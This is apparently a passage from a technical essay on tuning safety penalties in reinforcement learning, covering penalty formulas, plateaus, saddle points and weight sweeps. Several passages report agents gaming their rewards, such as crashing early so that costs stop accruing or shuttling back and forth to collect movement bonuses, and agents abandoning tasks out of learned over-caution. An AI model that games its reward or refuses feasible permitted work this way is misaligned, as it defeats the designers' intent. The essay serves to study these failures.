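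The harder test used PointGoal1-Hard, a modified task from Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot environments. A robot had to reach a series of goals on a plane, and touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. Over ten runs, the learned penalty gave both a much lower failure rate and lower returns than each of three other methods. These were TRPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm; a version of TRPO that adjusts a penalty weight during training; and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which works with the cost limit directly.

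This comparison doesn't show how much learning the penalty helped, because plain TRPO trained with a fixed penalty of only −1 and the main comparison included no larger fixed penalty. A hand-picked penalty similar in size to the learned one might have done as well, though someone would have had to find it. The main attraction of the same team's later paper, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), is that it spares the designer this search. The paper presents the gap between the highest and lowest value estimates as a penalty that works with any base algorithm and adds no setting to tune.

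The 2023 theory covers only unsafe states that end the episode. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues let episodes continue after a collision, their agent still had fewer violations than the other methods but struggled to do the task. This is probably because it received the full penalty on every step inside a hazard, while the formula is meant for a penalty received at most once per episode. The theory also treats all unsafe endings as equally bad, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. They suggest scaling the penalty by severity in future work, but a scaled-down penalty might fall below the sufficient size, in which case the guarantee would no longer cover the milder harms.

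### Discounting and delayed accidents

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a similar bound for discounted tasks. It turns every unsafe state into a trap, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of −K at each step. The agent may be unable to avoid an unsafe state even before reaching it, like a car sliding on ice towards a wall. The analysis assumes that an unsafe action leads to a trap within H steps, and that the agent can stay safe forever from any safe state.

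At best, the doomed agent earns the highest reward r_max for H steps and then −K forever. At worst, the safe agent earns the lowest reward r_min forever. Comparing the two discounted sums gives the condition that Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, also use:

K > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, K must exceed about 0.11. The agent receives this penalty at every step after the accident, so a designer who instead ends the episode with a single penalty must make it as large as the discounted total, K/(1 − γ), which is about 10.6. If the accident can come 100 steps after the mistake (H = 100), the single penalty must exceed 173, because discounting shrinks a distant penalty and the agent can collect rewards in the meantime.

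Above this threshold, the best policy from a safe state never incurs the penalty, so a larger K changes neither the policy nor its return. That policy can be over-cautious only if no safe policy does the task better. *Safe Value Functions* (2021), by Massiani and colleagues, studies how penalties can enforce safety using viability theory, the branch of control theory that studies the states from which a system can remain within its bounds. It also uses simple examples to suggest heuristics for choosing penalties and reward functions.

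### Penalties that start at the limit

A penalty large enough to make collisions as rare as possible is wrong for the warehouse owner who allows 0.10 collisions per delivery. That owner wants the robot to use the allowance, so the penalty should depend on the excess x = J_c(π) − d.

The simplest is a hinge, which is zero up to the limit and ηx beyond it. With η = 25, the delivery robot's extra collisions carry no penalty until the average reaches 0.10, and each one after that loses 25 points. Driving faster gains only 20 points per extra collision, so the best policy is exactly the one-third mixture that no fixed λ could single out. Any η above 20, the Lagrange multiplier for this limit, gives the same result. With η = 15, the robot chooses Fast.

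This is an advantage over r − λc, but the penalty depends on the policy's average cost, so it can't be implemented by changing one line of reward code. The algorithm has to estimate the average from recent episodes and add the penalty to its training objective. Those estimates are noisy, and the hinge's slope jumps from 0 to η at the limit, so training can oscillate around the limit. Several recent methods smooth the hinge or start the penalty below the limit.

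Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (2024), in *P2BPO*, replace the hinge with the softplus function:

softplus(x, β) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx))

The softplus approaches the hinge far from the limit on either side, but near the limit it is smooth and slightly above zero, so the penalty begins to affect a policy that is still within the limit. Its new parameter, β, sets how far inside the limit the penalty reaches, and larger values make the softplus more like the hinge. Dey and colleagues combine the softplus with a weight that rises while the policy exceeds the limit. The rising weight matters because the softplus has only half its full slope at x = 0. In the delivery example, a weight multiplying the softplus must exceed 40, twice the Lagrange multiplier, to keep the best mixture below 0.10 collisions.

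Dey and colleagues also prove a bound of m ln(2)/β on the difference between the best penalised value and the constrained solution's value, where m is the number of constraints, but their derivation supports it in only one direction. Smoothing can lower the score by at most this amount, but if the weight is too small, a policy can still score much higher by breaking the limit. In their tests on a simulated humanoid, β = 10 worked best. With β = 1, the cost oscillated slowly and returns were poor, and with β = 100, the cost fluctuated around the limit.

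In seven of eight tasks, each run with three seeds, they report the highest return among methods that met the cost limit. Even the best return within the limit can be very low. In CarButton1, one of those seven tasks, a simulated car has to press buttons. Their policy had an average cost of 24, just under the limit of 25, but its return was −0.2. Another method had a return of 21 with a cost of 275.

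### Barriers and bonuses inside the limit

A barrier penalty grows increasingly steep as a policy approaches the limit from inside. A pure logarithmic barrier becomes infinite at the limit, which gives training no usable gradient for a policy that has already crossed it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, therefore switch to a straight line just before the limit:

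φ(x) = −(1/τ) ln(−x) if x ≤ −1/τ²

φ(x) = τx − (1/τ) ln(1/τ²) + 1/τ otherwise

The two pieces meet with the same height and slope. The parameter τ caps the penalty's slope and controls how close to the limit a policy can comfortably get. With τ = 25, the delivery robot's best mixture has 0.098 collisions, slightly inside the limit. With τ = 10, the penalty never outweighs the 20 points per collision gained by driving faster, so Fast is the best policy. A larger τ reduces the unused allowance but makes the penalty bend almost as sharply as the hinge.

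Yang and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots with speed limits, using six seeds each. It had the highest return among the methods whose average cost met the limit on all four, and its cost was 3% to 6% below the limit. On the Ant robot, it had a return of 3,752 and a cost of 449, against a limit of 465. An older barrier method had a return of 3,966, but its cost of 505 exceeded the limit.

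The method also includes a bonus for exploring near the limit, with further parameters for its size and range. Yang and colleagues describe the bonus as encouraging behaviour that stays within bounds, but its formula uses the absolute size of an action's effect on expected cost. An action that raises the cost can therefore receive as large a bonus as one that lowers it, so the barrier has to steer the policy towards lower cost.

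Another option is to reward the policy for staying inside the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses a function called CELU, multiplied by a weight η:

CELU(x, α) = x if x ≥ 0, and α(e^(x/α) − 1) otherwise

When cost is above the limit, this penalty is the ordinary hinge. Below the limit it is negative, so subtracting it gives the policy a bonus. The bonus is capped at ηα because, if it kept growing as cost fell, the policy might do best by abandoning the task. The slope is continuous near the limit, so the push towards safety fades gradually as cost falls.

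The paper states that the method recovers a constrained solution whenever η is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier, but the delivery example shows that this is not exactly true in general. With η = 25 and α = 0.1, the bonus for lower cost is still worth more than speed at the limit, so the best mixture has only 0.078 collisions. With α = 0.5, the robot drives carefully every time.

The following table applies each penalty to the delivery robot, which can mix routes and has a limit of 0.10 collisions. The settings are illustrative, and the results follow from the formulas.

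| Penalty | Setting | Average collisions | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge, λJ_c | λ = 25 | 0.050 | 7.00 |
| Hinge | η = 25 | 0.100 | 8.00 |
| Softplus | weight 50, β = 100 | 0.096 | 7.92 |
| Logarithmic barrier | τ = 25 | 0.098 | 7.96 |
| Capped bonus | η = 25, α = 0.1 | 0.078 | 7.55 |

The hinge does best here because the calculation assumes perfect optimisation. The smoother penalties may make training steadier, but they lose some return. How much return they lose depends on a parameter whose suitable value changes with the task. The experiments with the capped bonus used α = 0.1 for navigation in Safety Gymnasium, 0.5 for the speed-limit tasks and 1.0 for a third set of environments. In two speed-limit tasks, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised returns but caused frequent violations.

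### Scaling the reward by estimated risk

The penalties so far subtract something from the objective. Honari and colleagues instead shrink the task reward when the agent is in danger. They train a second network, a safety critic, to estimate the discounted probability of a future violation, Q, which lies between 0 and 1. The shaped reward is

(1 − κQ) · r if r ≥ 0, and κQ · r if r < 0,

with a flat charge of −K when a violation happens. Here κ sets how strongly risk affects the reward. With κ = 1 and a 20% estimated risk, a reward of 1 becomes 0.8. The agent therefore gets a warning at every risky step, whereas the flat charge arrives only after the accident.

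The formula shrinks negative rewards to nothing as the estimated risk approaches zero. If a robot loses a point for every second it takes, that loss disappears when the estimated risk is zero, and so does the robot's reason to hurry. The method can therefore change the task's incentives even when safety is not at issue.

Honari and colleagues tested it on seven simulated tasks, including walking robots, a drone and a robotic hand holding an egg. One comparison method used the flat penalty alone, which helps show whether scaling the penalty is useful. They report that their method had better returns and safety in two tasks, and was safer at comparable returns in three more. In the remaining two, it had higher returns and was nearly the safest.

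The method is presented as a way to avoid tuning a safety threshold, but a different number, Δ, was tuned for each task. Δ is the margin by which the worst safe return exceeds an upper bound on the best unsafe one, and the safety guarantee requires it to be positive. In practice, meeting this requirement did not reliably lead to the best setting. A walking robot had fewer violations with a negative Δ, where no guarantee applies, while a four-legged robot needed a more cautious value.

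Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, scale the reward according to a cost limit. They add the cost so far in the episode to a critic's estimate of the cost still to come, and call the total z. They then multiply the reward by

f(z) = [bᵈ/(bᵈ − 1)] · (1 − b^(z − d))

The weight is 1 when z is zero, falls to 0 at the limit and becomes negative beyond it. The base b determines how sharply it falls. With b = 3 and a limit of 25, the weight is still 0.996 at a total of 20, then falls to about 0.67 at 24, −2 at 26 and −8 at 27. The agent therefore keeps nearly its full reward until it is close to the limit. Because the weight depends on predicted cost, the agent can respond before it reaches the limit. Zhang and Guo also let the policy gradient pass through the critic, so that training accounts for how each action changes the predicted cost. Learning slowed noticeably when they removed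 this gradient path.

Multiplying the reward by a negative weight works as a penalty only if the reward is positive. Past the limit, a weight of −8 turns a reward of −1 into +8, and an unsafe step with no task reward receives no penalty. Zhang and Guo discuss the effect on positive rewards, but navigation tasks like theirs commonly give negative rewards for moving away from the goal. Adding a constant to make every reward positive would avoid the sign change, but it would also alter how much the agent gains from staying in an episode longer.

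In six Safety Gym tasks with three runs each, their method kept costs close to the limit and had higher returns than two other methods that roughly kept to the limit. Larger values of b enforced the limit better but slightly lowered returns. The limit also had to start at twice its final value and tighten over 50 rounds, because an untrained critic can misjudge future costs and discourage exploration. Without this schedule, returns were much lower early in training on one task and stayed lower on a harder one.

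## How penalties create plateaus and saddle points

A safety penalty can discourage exploration, much as Zhang and Guo's untrained critic could, even when it doesn't change which policy is best.

### A crossing the robot has to learn

This example is an illustration with invented numbers. A delivery robot reaches a busy yard and attempts to cross it with probability p. Otherwise it stays where it is and scores 0. An attempt succeeds with probability q, the robot's skill. Success earns R points and failure loses λ points, so the expected score is

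J = p[qR − (1 − q)λ]

The best policy is p = 1 and q = 1, which scores R for any λ because a robot that never fails never incurs the penalty. In the earlier three-route example, a larger λ changed which route was best. Here, λ can only affect how the robot learns.

Suppose training adjusts p and q by following the slope of J in each:

∂J/∂p = q(R + λ) − λ

∂J/∂q = p(R + λ)

Attempting more often raises the score only if q is above the break-even skill, λ/(R + λ). With R = 10, this threshold is 0.33 for λ = 5 and 0.9 for λ = 90. The slope of the score with respect to q is proportional to p because the robot can only improve its crossing by attempting it.

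Both slopes are zero at p = 0 and q = λ/(R + λ). From there, raising p and q together increases J, while raising p and lowering q decreases it, so the point is a saddle. (It is an obstacle to training, unlike the Lagrangian saddle point, which is the solution that methods with adaptive weights try to reach.)

At p = 0 with a lower skill, raising p slightly would lower the score, and changing q does nothing because the robot never attempts the crossing. Staying put is then a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves on it. The penalty has produced an over-cautious policy, although a much better one exists even with the penalty counted.

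Now suppose R = 10 and the robot starts at p = 0.5 and q = 0.1. Each training step adds to each of p and q 0.0001 times its own slope, and keeps both between 0 and 1.

| Penalty λ | Break-even skill | Lowest p during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.44 | Perfect crossing after about 1,300 steps |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Perfect crossing after about 1,600 steps |
| 14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | Perfect crossing after about 2,200 steps |
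| 14.9 | 0.598 | 0.04 | Perfect crossing after about 3,100 steps |
| 16 | 0.62 | 0 | Attempts stop at a skill of 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0 | Attempts stop at a skill of 0.40 |

In every row, the robot starts below the break-even skill, so at first it attempts the crossing less often even as it gets better at it. Learning succeeds if its skill passes break-even before it stops attempting the crossing. The two slopes add up to (R + λ) × (p + q − break-even skill), so p + q keeps growing if it starts above the break-even skill and keeps shrinking if it starts below. Here p + q starts at 0.6, which is the break-even skill for λ = 15. The robot therefore learns to cross perfectly when λ is below 15 and stops attempting the crossing when λ is above 15. A similarly abrupt drop in performance appeared in tuning experiments in the game SafeLife.

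When λ is just below 15, training passes close to the saddle, where both slopes are small. Each time the distance from 15 shrinks tenfold, learning takes about 900 steps longer. Anyone who stopped the λ = 14.9 run early would see a robot that had almost stopped attempting the task, and might wrongly conclude that it was trapped.

### Ways past the trap

One common remedy is a warm start, which gives the robot some skill before training begins. That skill has to come from another source, such as demonstrations. If the robot starts with q = 0.5 instead of 0.1, the formula gives p + q = 1, which is above the break-even skill for every finite λ, so no finite penalty can trap it.

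Raising the penalty gradually lets the robot acquire that skill during training. After 200 steps at λ = 5, p + q has risen to 0.69. The designer can then switch to λ = 20, whose break-even skill is 0.67, and learning succeeds. Switching to λ = 40 then would fail, because its break-even skill is 0.8. The designer therefore has to choose several weights and when to switch between them, rather than a single weight. The robot also makes more reckless attempts early on, which may be fine in a simulator but not in a real yard.

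An exploration bonus of β points per attempt lowers the break-even skill to (λ − β)/(R + λ). With λ = 20, a bonus of 5 lowers it from 0.67 to 0.5, and the robot learns to cross. But if the yard is so busy that no robot can succeed more than 60% of the time, the bonus can reward the wrong choice. At a 60% success rate, an attempt loses 2 points on average without the bonus, so the robot should stay put, but gains 3 points with it. The designer has to remove the bonus once the robot has learned, or the bonus may encourage crossings that the penalty is meant to prevent.

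Forcing the robot to attempt at least 5% of crossings removes the need to reward it for attempting them. At λ = 20, its skill then rises slowly from 0.40, reaching the break-even level after about 1,800 steps, and it learns normally from there. During those steps, about half of the forced attempts fail.

### When the trap becomes a plateau

A neural network rarely sets a probability to exactly zero. To choose between two actions, it usually passes a number through a sigmoid, a smooth curve that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. If both p and q come from sigmoids and the slopes are exact, the flat trap becomes a plateau, and the robot eventually learns to cross for any λ. Before it does, its attempts fall to about one in 150 at λ = 20 and one in 19,000 at λ = 100.

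In practice, this may make little difference. A real algorithm estimates the slopes from batches of episodes, and if the agent makes an attempt in only one episode out of 19,000, then 99.5% of 100-episode batches contain no attempt. The designer would probably stop the run long before anything changed.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) finds nearly the same structure in a model that can answer or abstain and loses points for errors. The setting includes an anchor, a term that penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The gradients of the reward and the anchor share a factor that goes to zero as abstention becomes certain, so the anchor's pull back towards the original behaviour vanishes along with the reward gradient.

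The anchor also subtracts only a finite total from the score for complete abstention. So if the possible losses from answering outweigh the possible gains, complete abstention scores higher than the original model whenever the anchor is weaker than a certain threshold. A warm start from a competent model, with training anchored to that model, therefore does not by itself stop a penalty from driving the model into permanent caution.

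### A small penalty can speed up learning

Plateaus also occur without any penalty. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) constructs a problem in which only one of K actions earns a reward. A policy that turns action scores into probabilities and is trained with the exact gradient stays at least 0.9 below the maximum expected reward of 1 for a number of steps proportional to K. It almost never takes the rewarded action, so the gradient towards that action is tiny.

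In such cases, a penalty for failure can help, because it gives the agent something to learn from before its first success. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, analysed this with a model simple enough to solve. The agent is a perceptron, a one-layer neural network that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and chooses left or right according to the sign. A second perceptron, the teacher, defines the correct choice. In each episode, the agent makes T choices, then receives a reward η₁ if all were correct and a penalty η₂ otherwise. (Both numbers include the learning rate.)

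An untrained agent gets all 13 choices right about once in 8,192 episodes. Without a penalty, its weights change only after those rare successes, so performance stays flat for a long time and then jumps. With a penalty, every failure also changes the weights, and the agent leaves the plateau sooner.

With very many inputs, two numbers describe the whole course of learning. R measures how far the agent's weights line up with the teacher's, and Q measures their size. R changes over training time α as follows:

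dR/dα = [(η₁ + η₂)/√(2π)] · (1 + R/√Q) · P^(T−1) − η₂R√(2/(πQ))

P is the probability that a single choice is correct, 1 − arccos(R/√Q)/π. The first part of the equation pulls the agent towards the teacher. The penalty strengthens this pull, but the factor P^(T−1) makes the pull very weak at the start, when P is one half. The part after the minus sign reduces R, because each penalty pushes the agent away from its current choices, including the correct ones.

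The penalty also shrinks the agent's weights overall, but only their direction determines its choices. In the equation for the direction, ρ = R/√Q, these two effects cancel. The remaining direct harm is a loss of η₂²ρ/(2TQ), which comes from the random part of the updates. Early in training, almost every episode fails, so the agent makes many large changes that carry little information about which choices were wrong. If the penalty is too large, these random changes undo progress faster than the rare successes create it.

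### A second, poor solution

These forces can balance at more than one stable solution. Patel and colleagues held Q fixed, set T = 13 and mapped the results for different combinations of reward and penalty. For a given reward, small penalties leave only a good stable solution. Larger penalties add a poor one, and agents that start with random weights usually end up there. Still larger penalties leave only the poor solution.

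Solving their equation with η₁ = 1 and Q = 1 gives boundaries at penalties (η₂) of about 0.25 and 0.73. At η₂ = 0.24, an agent that starts with no alignment eventually makes 91% of its choices correctly. At η₂ = 0.26, it stops improving at 53%, barely better than guessing, even though a good stable solution still exists.

Convergence also slows near the first boundary. At a penalty of 0.24, progress almost stops when ρ is around 0.15, because the pull towards the teacher is only slightly stronger than the effect of the noise. Patel and colleagues measured how long the agent took to get within 1% of its final alignment. A small penalty shortened this time slightly, but larger ones lengthened it, and it grew steeply as the penalty approached the critical value. A penalty can therefore shorten the initial plateau and still lengthen training overall.

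The critical penalty depends on how hard the task is. When Patel and colleagues shortened episodes from T = 13 to T = 8, the range of penalties with two stable solutions shrank. When they also let the weights grow freely, a penalty of 0.045 led to one of two results depending on the starting weights, and a penalty of 0.05 always led to a poor one. Those penalties are about a twentieth of the reward, but an untrained agent fails 255 of every 256 episodes of this length. Starting with shorter episodes and lengthening them as the agent improves might therefore allow a larger penalty. Patel and colleagues derived such a schedule and found that it sped up learning when there was no penalty.

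The robot crossing the yard gets stuck because it stops collecting data, which the perceptron model leaves out. In the model, actions do not affect later states and the agent cannot opt out, so it keeps receiving useful data however badly it does. Its poor solution comes from noisy updates instead. A real agent could have both problems.

The model's penalty also applies to failure at the task rather than to a separate unsafe event. Patel and colleagues trained agents on the video games Bossfight and Pong, but those experiments used no penalty and varied only how strict the condition for a reward was. The evidence on penalties consists of the equations and matching simulations. In one set of simulations with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, larger penalties again sped up early learning, but learning failed when the penalty exceeded some size.

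### When two goals compete for one network

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) offers another explanation for plateaus, based on agents that must learn several things at once. Its smallest example has two situations and two actions. One action earns 1 point in the first situation, the other earns 1 point in the second, and wrong actions earn nothing. J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of acting correctly in each situation, and the agent maximises J₁ + J₂.

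The two situations share one parameter, a general tendency towards one action, so improving in one tends to make the agent worse in the other. With exact gradients, J₁ changes at the rate

dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

and J₂ follows the same equation with the labels swapped. Suppose J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.4. Then J₂ rises at a rate of about 0.094, and J₁ falls at about 0.005. The agent gets worse at what it already does badly until it has nearly mastered the other situation.

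Training can therefore pass close to the saddle point at J₁ = 0, J₂ = 1 (J₁ = 1, J₂ = 0 is also a saddle point). Near this point, J₂ can barely increase, and the agent learns very slowly in the first situation because it hardly ever takes the right action there. When the two probabilities add up to 1, the rate of total progress is 2J₁²(1 − J₁)², which is about 640 times lower at J₁ = 0.01 than at J₁ = 0.5.

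Schaul and colleagues conclude that such plateaus occur only when the parts of the objective interfere with each other and the agent learns more slowly about a part it performs badly. Of the runs that met both conditions and started with low performance, 20% crossed an extremely flat plateau. The plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own parameters, or when the agent learned from uniformly random actions or from the correct answers. With eight situations, most runs learned the later ones one at a time, and the time needed to escape each successive plateau grew exponentially.

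Schaul and colleagues did not test a safety penalty, so applying their result to a task reward and a safety term is an inference, and the result fits only partly. A robot that stays in its bay learns almost nothing about deliveries, so slow learning at low task performance is plausible. But a robot that collides constantly collects plenty of data about collisions. One would therefore expect plateaus near policies that are safe but useless, and not near policies that are productive but dangerous. Whether the two goals interfere depends on the task. Learning to cross the yard well serves both, but an untrained robot can avoid collisions sooner by staying put.

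*BXRL* (2026) describes a simulated highway driver that learned in roughly this order. The driver received rewards for speed and much larger penalties for collisions. In the first million time steps, it learned to slow down and keep to the right-hand lane, and its survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps, survival had reached 0.85. The driver learned to speed up only after that. Driving faster caused more collisions but raised its return.

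This is a single run, and other explanations are possible, but it shows that a cautious phase can be temporary. A slow driver can keep learning about speed because it still meets other cars and sometimes tries driving faster, unlike a robot that never enters the yard and so learns nothing about crossing it.

### Ending the episode after a violation

Many simulators end an episode as soon as something unsafe happens, which can remove false optima or create them, depending on the signs of the rewards. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, showed both effects with a simulated pendulum that a controller had to balance upright. The cost at each step was the square of the pendulum's angle from vertical plus the weighted square of the turning force. The controller multiplied the angle by a single parameter, θ, to get the force, so they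 could plot the total cost against θ.

The best controller had θ near −0.1. A false optimum lay near 0, where the controller did nothing and let the pendulum hang down. A heavier penalty on effort made this false optimum more competitive with the true one. Like a safety penalty, the effort penalty favors inaction in a controller that has not yet learned to act well. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare the result to a simulated humanoid that lies on the ground to save effort.

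They then ended the episode whenever the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians, or about 115 degrees. With positive rewards, this removed the false optimum, because a hanging pendulum no longer produced any reward. With costs, a new false optimum appeared at θ = 0.5, where the controller pushed the pendulum over quickly, which ended the episode and stopped the costs.

The delivery robot could learn the same behaviour. Suppose each step costs 1 point, a delivery takes 100 steps and earns 50, and a crash loses 60 and ends the episode. A trained robot that makes the delivery scores −50 in total, while one that crashes after 5 steps scores −65. But an untrained robot that wanders until a time limit of 300 steps scores −300. Crashing early is a large improvement on wandering, so training may move towards it, even though the crash penalty is large enough to make delivering the best policy.

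*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports a possible example of this. A robot arm had to reach a goal between pillars, and its reward consisted mostly of deductions for distance, time and other faults. In preliminary runs where collisions ended the episode, arms trained without an added term for keeping away from the pillars collapsed to a 100% collision rate. This may have happened because a collision stopped the deductions. Later experiments let the arm pass through the pillars and deducted 0.2 points for each step inside one.

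Giving an agent an alive bonus for every step it continues can stop it from trying to end the episode early. Hämäläinen and colleagues found that this removed the false optimum for the pendulum. For the delivery robot, a bonus of 1.5 points per step would make wandering for 300 steps worth 150 points, compared with 100 for a prompt delivery. The robot would no longer crash, but it would have no reason to deliver. The default suggested by Hämäläinen and colleagues, ending episodes early and using only positive rewards, carries the same risk in tasks where the agent should finish quickly. Their experiments could not reveal this risk because balancing a pendulum has no finish.

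*Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) describes a method that lets a simulated navigating robot carry on from where it hit an obstacle, up to a set number of collisions. This addresses the shortage of data, because the robot can practise parts of the route that it would rarely reach if every collision sent it back to the start. The learning algorithm still records each collision as final, so the collision's estimated value consists only of the penalty, and later rewards can't offset it. That value also leaves out the deductions that would have followed, so the method would not fix the problem with negative rewards.

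### A robot arm that never touched the button

*Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) gives the clearest experimental case of an over-cautious policy. A simulated robot arm had to press a button on a box, with a penalty for hitting any other part of the box. When the penalty was greatly increased, an existing training method called Domino produced policies that never touched the button and had returns close to zero. The arm could still have pressed the button without hitting the rest of the box, but an untrained arm that reaches for the button will often hit the box and incur the penalty.

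Their own method avoided this with a warm start. It first searched over complete arm movements, represented as smooth curves, and kept those that worked well and differed from one another. Then, during training, half of each batch came from the best of these movements. With the same high penalties, all the resulting policies pressed the button, but their returns were lower than with the normal penalty.

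Supplying examples was enough to fix the problem, which supports the explanation that the arm had failed to discover a safe way of pressing the button. The search needs many trial movements, including collisions, so the method moves the risk to an earlier stage, which is harmless in simulation. Domino is an unusual baseline because it trains several policies at once and rewards them for behaving differently. An ordinary algorithm might fail at a different penalty, though the same reasoning should apply.

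More exploration did not always help. Even with the normal penalty, Braun and colleagues found that adding random noise to the policy's parameters made the arm hit the box often, and the final policies tended to avoid pressing the button. Extra exploration helps an agent only if some of the added attempts succeed. If nearly all of them end in penalties, they give the agent more evidence to stay away.

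Other robotics researchers reward movement directly. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a car-like robot to leave a dead end, with 500 points for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −500 for a crash. The robot also earns small rewards for driving and turning, which discourage it from freezing, and a reward for moving towards the exit. Since these rewards are not potential-based, they can change which policy is best. The rewards for driving and turning don't depend on progress, so a robot could collect them by shuttling back and forth. The large terminal rewards are presumably meant to prevent this.

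*Sight Over Site* (2025) instead makes standing still unattractive. Its inspection robot loses points if it stays in almost the same place for more than three steps, which the paper finds particularly effective for escaping local optima. The robot also receives the same penalty for running out of time as for a collision. In the crossing example, charging λ for staying put as well as for failing changes the score to

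J = pq(R + λ) − λ

The slope for p is then q(R + λ), which is positive whenever the robot has any skill, so the trap disappears for every λ. But the penalty also no longer deters the robot from attempting crossings. Even a robot that can never succeed more than 1% of the time would do best by attempting every crossing, because the penalty for failing is no larger than the penalty for staying put.

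## What hand-tuning the weight involves

Designers usually find λ by trial and error. They pick a weight, train an agent to the end, run it for a number of test episodes and record its average return and cost. They then raise λ if there were too many unsafe events, or lower it if the agent was too cautious, and train a new agent from scratch. Stopping poor runs early would save time, but an agent on a plateau can appear to have stopped attempting the task when it is still slowly learning.

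Every guess therefore takes a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues count the runs in an example from outside reinforcement learning, where a neural network had to classify data using no more than half of its parameters. They penalised the number of parameters in use. One penalty coefficient left 85% of the parameters active and another left 25%, so a suitable value lay between the two. They then used bisection, trying a value inside the range and keeping whichever part still contained the target. Five more runs brought the network to within one percentage point of 50%, making seven in all.

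Reinforcement learning will often need several runs at each weight, because bisection works only if the results reliably show whether the weight is too high or too low. A larger weight never makes the best policy less safe, but the policy that training reaches also depends on the random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters and the agent's random choices. One unlucky run can send the search into the wrong part of the range. Training ten agents at each of seven weights would reduce that risk, but it would take 70 runs.

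### Why the number is hard to guess

A weight converts one unit into another, and there is often no natural conversion rate. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the five-term reward that came with CARLA, a driving simulator. The car earns 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed. It loses 2 points each for moving fully onto the pavement and fully into the other lane, and 0.00002 points for total collision damage.

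The car's caution is hard to predict from these numbers. Knox and colleagues estimate that on a 1 km route, a perfect trip returns 1,003 points and a trip that ends in a crash halfway returns 501. Of the 502 points lost, 500 are for distance the car never covered and 2 are for leaving its lane, so the damage term contributes almost nothing. The main deterrent is that a crash ends the episode. If the simulator let the car drive on after a crash, nearly all of the deterrent would disappear, even though the reward function would be the same.

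The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the task rewards, as with the warehouse robot, and on the discount factor γ. If γ drops from 0.99 to 0.97, a penalty 100 steps away falls from 37% of its full value to 5%, even if λ stays the same.

Behaviour also does not change in proportion to the weight. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with another task outside reinforcement learning, in which a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest, up to 1, gave averages between about 50% and 54%, while the other six, starting at 2.15, gave 75% or more. Of the coefficients that met the requirement, the one that came closest to 70% gave an accuracy of 74%, whereas a method that targeted 70% directly reached 84%. A finer search might have found a suitable coefficient, as Ramirez and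 colleagues acknowledge, but the designer would first have to know which range to search.

Tuning several penalties takes a much larger search because their weights interact. If a car loses points for leaving its lane, raising that penalty also discourages it from swerving around a pedestrian, so the collision weight may need to rise as well. Trying 25 values for each weight takes 25 runs with one penalty, 625 with two and 15,625 with three, before any repeats with different seeds. In practice, designers search less thoroughly, so they can't be sure they have found the best combination.

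### Sweeps in SafeLife and on a balancing task

A sweep, which trains agents at many weights and compares the results, can also show that none of the weights works. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, by Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking such experiments, reports sweeps in the game SafeLife. The game's levels are full of patterns from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. The penalty was the weight, λ, times the agent's side effects, meaning its disruption of patterns that were not part of its task.

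In the easiest task, agents had to remove patterns. While λ was small, its exact value made little difference to performance or safety. Once λ reached about 0.35, performance dropped quickly. Side effects fell to near zero at slightly higher values because the agents had given up the task. At the values in between, agents did badly at the task without yet being safe.

A trade-off between reward and safety can't explain that middle range. The agents there earn less than agents trained with smaller weights and do at least as much damage, so they score lower on r − λc at every weight, including the one they were trained with. Training must therefore have missed the best policy. The robot that stops trying to cross the yard before it has learned how is a similar case. Weights & Biases likewise concludes that an abrupt trade-off of this kind calls for new training techniques, and that finding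 the right balance can't be expected to solve it.

In the second task, agents had to create patterns in marked squares without disturbing the green patterns in the way. They could earn moderately high rewards or cause few side effects, but not both. Weights & Biases judged them by the score

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects,

where length is the number of steps taken. An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores exactly zero. Every agent in the sweep scored below that.

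The finding that the agents did worse than doing nothing depends partly on the scoring formula, which is itself a weighted sum with hand-picked weights. An agent that earns a reward of 0.5 in 1,000 steps gets 37.5 points and loses them all once its side effects exceed 0.19. If the formula multiplied side effects by 100 instead of 200, some agents might have beaten the idle one. No penalty weight tested in the sweep produced an agent that was both productive and careful, but the comparison with the idle agent holds only when side effects are multiplied by 200.

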